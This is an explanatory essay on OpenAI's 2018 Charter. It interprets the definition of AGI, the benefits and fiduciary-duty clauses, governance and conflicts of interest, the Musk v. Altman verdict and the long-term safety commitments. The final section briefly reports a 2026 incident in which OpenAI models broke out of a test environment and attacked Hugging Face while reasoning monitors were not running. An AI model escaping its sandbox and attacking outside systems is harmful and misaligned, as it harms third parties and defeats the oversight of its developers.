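# The OpenAI Charter of 2018: what its four principles say and how to judge whether they are kept

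## What the Charter is and how to apply its definition of AGI

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement of purpose that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in April 2018. It contains a mission, a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and four principles for pursuing the mission. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the page unchanged since at least March 2019.

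In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory that relied on donations. It had no products or commercial revenue in its early years, as OpenAI (2024) recalled in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*. People close to the laboratory doubted that donations would be enough. In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not seriously compete with Google. By March Sam Altman, another co-founder, was considering letting large corporations invest for a capped return. Both messages are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of court documents and emails that OpenAI released.

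The page opens with a short preamble, which describes the Charter as the product of two years' work on strategy and concedes that the timeline to AGI is uncertain. The mission sentence follows and includes the definition of AGI. The four principles, each a few sentences long, come next: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation.

On 2 April 2018, Altman emailed Musk a near-final draft of the Charter, said that OpenAI planned to release it the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk had just left OpenAI's board or was about to; a week earlier, an adviser had reminded him that he still had to send the resignation email. He replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. The draft matches the published mission and principles almost word for word, but one of the few differences is an important change to the definition of AGI.

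### "Ensure" rather than "build"

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In June 2015, Altman proposed a different mission to Musk, which was "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. The Charter treats building AGI as a means to the mission. OpenAI will attempt to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome."

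An act serves the mission if it makes a good outcome for humanity more likely. Getting to AGI first matters only to the extent that it helps with that. If OpenAI publishes a method for keeping advanced systems under control, and a rival adopts it and then builds AGI that goes well for everyone, OpenAI has fulfilled its mission without building AGI. If the rival had succeeded without OpenAI's help, the world would be just as well off, but the Charter's wording would not quite cover the case, because it requires that "our work" contribute.

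The mission sentence uses the word "ensure", but it is better read as a statement of purpose than as a guarantee, since no laboratory controls what the others build. On this reading, OpenAI can fall short of the mission without breaking its word, but it cannot knowingly work against the mission and still claim to follow the Charter. The Charter's actual promises come later, in the principles, which use the verb "commit".

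Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, stressed the same verb. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the requirement that OpenAI's new for-profit company adopt the Charter, partly because the Charter separates building AGI from ensuring that it is safe and benefits everyone. The campaign worried that OpenAI had started to describe its mission as if making useful AI tools were the main way to advance it. The campaign's *An Open Letter* goes further and interprets the mission sentence as placing both competitive and financial goals below the charitable purpose. The wording supports the claim about competition, because it allows OpenAI to count a rival's success as its own. The mission sentence doesn't mention money, so the claim about financial goals has to rest on other parts of the Charter.

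OpenAI has interpreted its mission in different ways. In 2024 it described the mission as a "continuous objective" rather than the building of any single system. That fits "ensure" better than "fulfilled", which implies a point at which the job is done. (The same post dates the "ensure" wording to 2019, though it was already in Altman's email of April 2018.) In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made building central again, explaining that the mission "means building systems that help people do more of what they choose" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026).

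### The definition, term by term

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Nearly every word in that definition can be interpreted in more than one way.

A Chinese news item, Sina's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026), divides the definition into two thresholds. A system must carry a fairly complete chain of work through by itself, and it must do better than people in most economic activity. This is a useful starting point because a system can pass one threshold and fail the other. A program that drafts better contracts than a lawyer but needs a person to set up and check each step is not autonomous enough. A warehouse robot that runs unattended for weeks is autonomous, but its range of work is too narrow. The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much autonomy is required. A workable standard might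 be the amount of supervision that a competent person in the same job needs, since few employees work with total independence and it would be strange to require it of a system.

The plural "systems" could mean that each system must meet the definition on its own, or that a collection can meet it together, with one system for law, another for accounts and a third for driving, so that together they cover most work. OpenAI's 2024 post repeats the definition in a footnote as "A highly autonomous system". The singular favours the first reading, as does the word "general". Still, someone concerned about the effect on jobs or on the distribution of power has little reason to care whether one model or many did the work.

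Applying the definition requires deciding how to measure "outperform." A system might produce a slightly worse legal memo than an associate would, but do it in four minutes for a dollar. Many clients would be better off with the system's memo, though not a client with a lot at stake. Read strictly, the word requires better work, since OpenAI could have written "match" and did not. If cost and speed also count, systems will outperform people sooner at work where adequate quality is enough, and later at work where the machine costs more to run than a person costs to hire.

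The definition also leaves open which humans an AI must outperform. Almost any surgical robot would beat an adult picked at random, but that would not make its surgery worth paying for. Because the definition concerns economically valuable work, the natural comparison is with people who do that work for a living, though there is still a wide range of skill between the typical practitioner and the best one. It is also unclear whether those people may use AI, a question that hardly arose in 2018. If an accountant with an AI assistant does better than the AI alone, it is not obvious that the AI has outperformed accountants.

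"Economically valuable work" is the broadest term in the definition. It doesn't exclude physical work, so the paid work of plumbers, nurses and farm workers counts. Anyone who calls a system AGI based only on what it does at a computer has narrowed the definition, knowingly or not. Unpaid work is harder to classify. Looking after an elderly parent has economic value, because hiring a replacement would cost money, but it has no wage to count. The work people do for pay also changes over time. If only the work that people currently do for pay counts, then once a machine does a task cheaply, the task's price falls and it shrinks or vanishes from the total. A system could therefore take over one occupation after another and never reach "most". Fixing the list of work at some date, say 2018, solves that problem but leaves out jobs invented since.

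The draft that Musk saw referred to "economically-valuable *creative* work". The published definition drops "creative", so it also covers routine work such as data entry, deliveries, cleaning and most bookkeeping. This made AGI harder to reach for some systems and easier for others. A system that writes, designs and invents better than people but cannot lift a box might have met the draft definition and could fail the published one. The change helps a system that does routine work well but has no new ideas, since routine work now counts in its favour. Dropping the word also moved the definition away from a kind of ability and towards the economy as a whole.

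### What "most" is most of

"Most" ordinarily means more than half, but the Charter doesn't specify what unit to count. The choice of unit can determine whether a system meets the definition. In an invented economy, for example, desk work makes up 70% of the types of task people do, 40% of their working hours and 55% of their pay, and hands-on work makes up the rest. A new system outperforms people on 90% of desk work, spread evenly, and on no hands-on work.

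| Unit of count | Desk work's share | Share on which the system outperforms people | "Most"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of task | 70% | 0.9 × 70% = 63% | Yes |
| Hours worked | 40% | 0.9 × 40% = 36% | No |
| Pay | 55% | 0.9 × 55% = 49.5% | No, just |

People who agree on every fact about this system could still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the answer depends on how they measure work. Measured by pay, the system would need to beat people on about 91% of desk work to qualify, so a small improvement would be enough. Measured by hours, it could do all desk work perfectly and still fall short, because desk work is only 40% of the total. If hands-on work is excluded from the start, the system beats people on 90% of the work by either measure and qualifies already.

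Counting types of task is the weakest of these options, since the answer depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Pay seems closest to the words "economically valuable", even though wages also reflect scarcity and bargaining power. But this is a question of interpretation, and the word "work" supports measuring by hours instead.

### Rival definitions, and tests on paid work

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, credits the Charter's definition with being measurable and with focusing on what a system can do, regardless of how it works internally. But it objects to using economic value as the measure, because some of what people mean by intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, has no clear price. It adds that a system might be able to do valuable work but never be used for it, for legal or social reasons. The paper's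 own scheme grades systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform (the median for "competent", the 90th percentile for "expert"), does not require physical ability, and grades autonomy separately. This answers several questions the Charter leaves open, including which humans to compare systems with.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI without reference to the economy, as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weights them equally, and scores models on them. GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost no marks for storing long-term memories. This approach shows where a system is lacking. But the equal weights are no less arbitrary than a count by hours or pay, and a high score would not show whether the system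 can hold down a job. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the last point, since they set out to define human-level AI and leave its economic effects to others.

For the Charter's purposes, such comparisons of intelligence matter less than a system's effects. The principles concern concentrated power, races between developers and benefits for everyone, and a system that does most of the economy's work raises all of these issues whether or not people would consider it intelligent.

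Other critics object to the term itself. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the AI industry, described "AGI" as a driver of investment and sales and a tool for marketing and recruitment. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) also called it a marketing term in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. These criticisms don't make the Charter's definition impossible to apply, but they are a good reason to discount what OpenAI announces about its own systems and to look for tests.

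Two tests of paid work come close to measuring parts of the definition. One is GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work, across 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Other experts then compared the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. GDPval tests whether models "outperform humans" by comparing the quality of their work with that of experts, though a tie is not strictly outperforming. It is little help in judging whether a model is "highly autonomous", because the model gets a well-specified task with the materials attached. It also can't settle whether models outperform humans at "most"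 economically valuable work, because it includes only tasks that a person can do at a computer.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, is a better test of autonomy. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, which took freelancers about 29 hours on average. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The index also leaves out hands-on work.

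Models from the same autumn nearly matched experts on the first test and failed almost everything on the second. Much of that gap reflects the difference between doing a defined task well and completing a whole job, which is also the difference between the Charter's two thresholds. All of these scores date from 2025, so they are little guide to the models released since.

### The same word in other senses

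OpenAI has not kept to the Charter's definition. Its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and reporters still use that version. For example, Constantin (2026) gives it as OpenAI's definition in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. This version doesn't mention autonomy or work. An AI adviser that acts only when asked a question could be smarter than humans and still fail the Charter's test. A large number of competent but unimaginative AI clerks might pass that test without being smarter than humans.

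The June 2026 plan uses "AGI" differently. Altman and Pachocki write that one of OpenAI's three main goals is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They also write that entirely automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. The "personal AGI" sounds more like a very capable assistant than a replacement for most workers. The two senses can be reconciled, since a system able to do most jobs could still be used to help one person. But OpenAI could give billions of people excellent assistants that don't meet the Charter's definition.

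The definition of AGI mattered most financially in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest early investor. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which meant that AGI itself would fall outside the deal. The Charter's definition was too loose for a contract. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, and that Willison summarises, a 2023 agreement treated AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This test differs from the Charter's because a narrow system that designed a few hugely profitable drugs could pass it, while one that did most of the world's work at cost would not.

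In October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A joint statement in February 2026 left the contractual definition and the process unchanged. Both had apparently been dropped by 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, that Microsoft would hold a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.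 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed this in September, telling reporters that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

### Who may declare that AGI exists

Brockman closed the launch briefing for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage from The New Stack that Siegler quotes.

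His case, as Sina relays it from a later interview, rests on Astra's ability to work autonomously for long stretches and to operate a computer, both of which concern the first threshold. OpenAI's demonstrations, which included formatting a legal contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return, show range, but they do not establish how much of the economy's work Astra does better than people. The education writer Stefan Bauschard made that objection the day after the launch in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026). He settled on "proto-AGI", partly because the public evidence did not show superiority at most economically valuable work. Under the Charter's wording, he is right to point to that gap, at least if hands-on work counts.

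The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a system is AGI, or how, although several of its commitments refer to AGI. One is the promise to stop competing with a suitable project that comes close to building it first. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's page on corporate structure once stated that "the board determines when we've attained AGI", and the same passage excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences. Gizmodo pointed out that this left the decision to six people. The current page, OpenAI's *Our structure*, has no such sentence. The board of the nonprofit that controls the company can still intervene on safety and security and appoint the company's directors, but Not For Private Gain notes that the board has lost the right to govern AGI itself.

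That leaves anyone free to apply the definition. If OpenAI's board announced that AGI had arrived, the announcement would be evidence of what the directors believe, but under the Charter it would have no more authority than Bauschard's verdict. OpenAI also cannot put off a commitment that depends on AGI by declining to use the word.

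## The duty to humanity and who can enforce it

In the first of the Charter's four principles, broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI commits to use any influence it obtains "over AGI's deployment" to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. It also commits to avoid enabling harmful uses of "AI or AGI", which covers the products it already sells. Only the first commitment depends on AGI, so someone who thinks AGI is decades away can still hold OpenAI to the second today.

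### Influence, benefit and power

The duty applies to "any influence we obtain," so it grows with OpenAI's influence. If nobody used its models or listened to its advice, OpenAI would owe very little. The phrase covers more than OpenAI's own products, since advice to a government or a contract with a reseller can affect how AGI reaches people.

The Charter is less clear about whether OpenAI may give its influence away. When Microsoft's licences excluded AGI, OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialise AGI if that served humanity best. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has since lost that freedom. Handing over control is a way of using influence, which suggests that the commitment covers it. A narrower reading would cover only the influence OpenAI still has, but OpenAI could then escape the duty by signing contracts that give control to others.

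"The benefit of all" could mean the benefit of each person or the largest total benefit. Suppose a town of 100 people can deploy an AGI in two ways. The first plan produces the larger total, a net gain of $1 million a year, but ten people lose $8,000 each while the other 90 gain $12,000 each. The second plan benefits each person by $3,000 a year, for a total of $300,000.

Neither reading works well alone. Requiring a gain for each person would rule out nearly any technology, because some translator or driver will lose work to it. Counting only the total would make the principle's title, which is about distribution, pointless. In the example, moving $110,000 a year from the winners to the losers would leave the ten losers with a gain of $3,000 each and the 90 winners with a gain of about $10,800 each. The Charter's wording best fits this outcome, in which large gains reach nearly everyone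 and those who would otherwise lose are compensated.

OpenAI (2019) applied the idea to its finances when it announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary of the nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

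The nonprofit does better with shares than with caps if OpenAI is moderately successful, but worse if AGI makes OpenAI extremely rich, which is the outcome the benefits principle is mainly about. If the caps had added up to $1 trillion (an invented figure, since the real total is not public), the nonprofit would have received more under the old arrangement once total returns passed about $1.35 trillion, leaving the warrant aside. At $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion.

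The benefits of AI include access as well as money. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, cites ChatGPT's free access and more than 500 million users as proof that OpenAI distributes AI's benefits broadly. This is good evidence of access to today's AI, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with AGI, which could be far more expensive to run or far more valuable to keep for a few customers.

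"Avoid enabling" demands more than "do not cause" and less than "prevent". A company enables a use when it supplies the means, even if the customer chooses the purpose. On a strict reading, OpenAI would break the promise whenever its models helped someone do serious damage, a standard no general-purpose product could meet. A fairer test is whether OpenAI could foresee the use and had a practical way to stop it. OpenAI would fail this test if it sold a model to a client that had announced plans for mass surveillance, but not if it served a user who hid his intentions well.

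The word "unduly" implies that some concentration of power is acceptable. The Charter could hardly rule out all of it, because OpenAI also expects to need "substantial resources", which are a form of power. The Charter does not say how much concentration is too much, but a sensible test is whether anyone can still check the power or take it back. A tax authority that uses AI to catch more evasion becomes more powerful, but courts and voters can still restrain it. If a ruler used AI to replace every official and soldier who might refuse an unlawful order, nobody could take back the ruler's power.

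Not For Private Gain quotes an interview in which Altman used OpenAI as his example. He imagined that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and said that one group of investors should certainly not have that. In the policy agenda it published in June, OpenAI (2026) promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". This wording drops the Charter's "unduly", but it also replaces "avoid" with the softer "resist".

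The same clause can also be used to argue for making OpenAI bigger. In its letter to California, OpenAI warned that if it could not raise enough capital, a few powerful people and companies that do not focus on the public interest might end up controlling AGI. That argument works only if OpenAI itself is accountable to the public.

### What a fiduciary duty to humanity could mean

The Charter's next sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is someone legally required to act for another's benefit, such as a trustee or a company director. The duty of loyalty requires fiduciaries to put the other party's interests ahead of their own. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay proper attention before deciding. Directors of an ordinary company owe both duties to the company and its shareholders. If a director sells the company his own land at an inflated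 price, the company can sue him, or a shareholder can sue on its behalf.

On 31 January 2018, before the Charter existed, Brockman told Musk by email that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit and that its fiduciary duty should be to humanity. The two points are connected because a nonprofit has no shareholders with a competing claim on its directors' loyalty.

"Primary" implies that OpenAI also has secondary duties, presumably to investors, employees and customers. The word could mean that humanity's interests always prevail or only that they weigh more. Suppose that releasing a model would earn $5 billion but expose the public to a slight extra risk. On the first reading, the $5 billion matters only if it also helps humanity. On the second, a large enough profit could justify the risk. In 2019 OpenAI took the stricter first reading, announcing that the for-profit's obligation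 to the Charter "always comes first", even if investors and employees lost their whole stake.

Humanity is also an awkward beneficiary because its members' interests conflict. A trustee for two sisters can find out what each needs and treat them fairly, but humanity includes drivers who would lose their jobs to AI, passengers who would pay less for a ride, patients who need faster medical research, and later generations who would live with the results of an accident. Nearly any decision serves some of these people. A long-standing objection in corporate law is that managers who must serve everyone can justify any decision, and so are accountable to no one. On this view, OpenAI's duty to humanity is only a slogan, even though it uses a legal term.

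Charity law reasonably treats a duty to a vast group of people as a duty to a purpose. The directors of a cancer charity must pursue its stated aim, but they don't have to balance the wishes of every patient. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." Not For Private Gain relies on this case in its open letter, which the law professors Lucian Bebchuk, Lawrence Lessig and Michael Dorff signed. Altman described the duty similarly when he testified to Congress in 2023 that each director had to act to further the mission and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, "not OpenAI investors."

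A director would breach a duty of this kind by selling the nonprofit's shares cheaply to a friend, or by approving a dangerous release without reading the test results. The duty is much less help in deciding whether OpenAI should spend a billion dollars on free access or on safety research, because a loyal and careful director could choose either. The phrase therefore has legal content, but it protects humanity from disloyalty and neglect much more than from bad judgement.

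Almost none of the beneficiaries of OpenAI's duty to humanity can go to court to enforce it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises the charitable assets that OpenAI holds there. A private person can ask to sue in the state's name, as a relator, but California refused Musk's application in April 2025. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on the two states' elected attorneys general.

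### From the investor papers to the 2025 agreements

A statement on a website does not ordinarily create a fiduciary duty. The Charter first gained legal force in 2019, when OpenAI required every investor and employee of OpenAI LP to sign an agreement that put the Charter ahead of their returns. Their paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. The operating agreement of OpenAI LP's successor, quoted in a follow-up letter by Not For Private Gain (2025), gave the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." It also advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation.

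In 2019, someone asked Brockman why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public benefit. He replied that OpenAI needed custom rules, and the first on his list was "Fiduciary duty to the charter". This duty was owed to a document instead of to humanity, which made it easier to apply. Investors who complained about lost profits would have had to explain why the contract they had signed did not rule out their complaint.

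The structure came under pressure in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman as directors. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Within days it reinstated him as chief executive, which OpenAI attributes to broad support, including from virtually all of its employees. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report that investors considered suing the board at the time.

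A coalition of nonprofits and labour leaders later argued that the employees had been protecting their financial stakes. OpenAI called that claim outrageous and said there was no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity. Whatever the employees' motives, their contracts could put the Charter ahead of their shares but could not make them stay. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. No court ruled on whether the dismissal, or its reversal, fulfilled the duty to humanity.

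In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its for-profit with a public benefit corporation (PBC), and agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware replaced the 2019 contracts. The agreements describe the Charter's role differently. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." The Delaware Department of Justice announced that its terms include the PBC "using the principles" in the Charter.

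If the California clause only requires publication, OpenAI can satisfy it by keeping the Charter online while ignoring every principle in it. If the words "will use" are also a promise, ignoring the principles breaks the agreement. The grammar supports the first interpretation, because "publish" is the main verb and the rest describes the document. But an attorney general would gain little by bargaining for a web page that already existed, which supports the second. A lawyer in Delaware's office called the Charter one of the key concessions it had obtained. Not For Private Gain (2026) uses both interpretations in its September review of OpenAI's compliance. It marks OpenAI as compliant because the Charter is still online, but elsewhere it says that the agreements require the company to adopt the Charter's principles.

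California's agreement also leaves the text of the Charter open to change. It identifies the Charter by its address on OpenAI's website and does not attach a copy. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but the list of changes that require notice does not mention the Charter.

Not For Private Gain welcomed the concession but noted that the promise to stop competing with a safer rival is missing from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company in law. The promise would have to be there to bind the company legally, and the same reasoning applies to any other Charter promise that the certificate omits. California can still sue OpenAI in San Francisco for breaching the agreement, but only the two parties can rely on it.

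The certificate does include one rule, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. On everything else, Delaware law requires them to balance the public benefit, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the interests of shareholders. A director voting on whether to delay a model because its biological safety tests are incomplete must ignore the lost revenue, but may consider revenue when voting on whether to end free access or offer one bank exclusive use of a model.

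The duty to humanity is therefore "primary" in the strict sense only for safety and security. This principle concerns who gets the benefits of AI, and most decisions about that fall under the balancing rule. Not For Private Gain regretted that the stricter rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict. The boundary between the two rules is also unclear because OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". The directors might treat a military contract that could concentrate power as a security issue or as ordinary business.

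Balancing is also hard to enforce. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain called a public benefit corporation's duty to its stated benefit "toothless in practice", drawing on a book by Dorff, who co-signed the letter. Only shareholders with significant holdings can sue over it, and no reported case showed any doing so in the decade or so since Delaware passed its law. Dorff thinks a duty to a public purpose can work when an attorney general enforces it against a charity, but rarely works when it depends on investors.

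### Conflicts of interest and the shared boards

At the end of the benefits principle, OpenAI says it expects to need a lot of money but will "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Minimising conflicts means reducing them as far as practicable, so some may remain. Paying researchers in shares gives them a reason to favour profit, but OpenAI might not be able to hire them otherwise. A conflict is harder to excuse if OpenAI could remove it with little harm to the mission.

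Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, an advocacy site. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. California's agreement required a second nonprofit-only director by late October, so Christiano's appointment met the minimum about six weeks early.

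A parent organisation often puts its own directors on a subsidiary's board to follow what the subsidiary is doing and represent the parent's aims. That works well when both boards have the same duties, but the duties of OpenAI's two boards have differed since October 2025. The nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to the mission, while the company's directors must balance it against shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. The nonprofit's main power over the company is to appoint and remove the company's directors. Nine people sit on both boards, so most of those who would have to use this power are also subject to it.

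In defending its governance, OpenAI told California that the nonprofit would keep control through its power over appointments, and that OpenAI had added independent directors, a stronger conflicts policy and a whistleblower hotline after 2023. On its corporate structure page, OpenAI says the new form ensures that the mission and commercial success "advance together". When Christiano joined, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. It also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board.

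These points answer the charge that nobody independent is watching better than the charge that nine directors have two loyalties. OpenAI promised in the Charter to minimise conflicts because the mission and commercial success sometimes won't advance together, so it cannot assume that they always will. The agreement with California requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which may help them notice a conflict but does not remove it. Appointing more directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board would reduce the conflict directly. Unless OpenAI can show that this would harm the mission, it has not minimised the conflict.

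There is some evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers. The consumer advocate Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. However, Kolter later testified in court that his committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. His testimony weakens Weissman's claim where safety is concerned, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit has ever overruled the company on prices, access or profits.

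Directors' outside investments create a different conflict. OpenAI Report Card lists personal stakes of Altman's, revealed through *Musk v. Altman*, worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. It also describes a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The 2019 rules let only directors without a stake in OpenAI LP vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, but that kind of rule does not address a director's stake in a supplier. The Charter's sentence on conflicts of interest is broad enough to cover stakes in both OpenAI and its suppliers. Minimising a conflict over a supplier would at least mean disclosing the stake and keeping its owner out of the decision.

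### What Musk v. Altman decided

Musk's lawsuit looked likely to test the duty in court, but only indirectly, because he sued over his own past donations and not as an ordinary member of humanity. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves unjustly and of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the purpose for which OpenAI had accepted donations. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. A victory would have directly established only what OpenAI had to do to honor the purpose of those donations, not what it owes under the Charter.

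The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to FindLaw, he had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two years to bring the unjust enrichment claim. He filed in August 2024. Musk testified that he did not realise until 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion, that OpenAI was no longer operating as a nonprofit. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

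The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict therefore does not establish whether OpenAI kept to its mission. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where he would first have to overturn the finding on timing. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge had suggested this would be difficult.

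The attorneys general can act independently of Musk's case. In its September review, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. Its main evidence was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A security failure does not prove that directors put profit first, since careful directors who consider only the mission can also make mistakes. To establish a breach, an investigator would need to know what the directors and the safety committee knew and why they acted as they did, and little of that is public. California's attorney general, who has said his office is investigating the incident, can ask them for this information.

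## Long-term safety and the promise to stop competing

The Hugging Face incident is also relevant to the Charter's second principle, long-term safety, in which OpenAI commits to do the research "required to make AGI safe" and to get the AI community to adopt it. OpenAI also promises that if a suitable project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and help it. This promise is called the stop-and-assist commitment.

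### Safety research and the word "safely"

The word "required" means that how much research OpenAI must do depends on how hard the problem is. If OpenAI doubled its spending on safety but then built AGI without knowing how to control it, it would not have done the research required. It need not do all of that research itself, since repeating what a university has already solved would help nobody. Getting others to adopt the results takes more than publishing them. Rivals would probably ignore a monitoring method that doubled their running costs. OpenAI would then have to make the method cheaper or argue for a law requiring it.

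OpenAI's record here is mixed. OpenAI Report Card lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Some of the researchers may have continued their work elsewhere in the company, though several safety leaders left. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups would examine its safeguards, its monitoring and whether its models behave as intended. The Hugging Face incident looks more like a failure to use safety research than a failure to do it. OpenAI had already built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Not For Private Gain notes its admission that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI's promise that the AI community would adopt such methods also applies to OpenAI itself.

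The principle contains no promise to hold back an unsafe system. OpenAI could do excellent research, learn from it that a model was dangerous and release the model anyway without breaking the research commitment. That would go against the mission, but the mission sentence gives no rule for when to stop. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework has such a rule. It requires OpenAI to stop developing a model further once the model reaches "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI research. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI left this rule out of the narrower framework it published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking that narrower framework.

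The rule soon applied to a real case. As GPT-6 Astra approached critical capability in cyber operations, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI had left the safeguards for critical models to a later update of its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain's September review found that it had still not made that update, so OpenAI was choosing its precautions as it went along.

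OpenAI has also dropped safety from the mission it reports to the US tax authorities. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the filings. Those for 2022 and 2023 described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", and earlier ones referred to safe AI technology. The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, has only the Charter's mission sentence, which mentions benefit but not safety.

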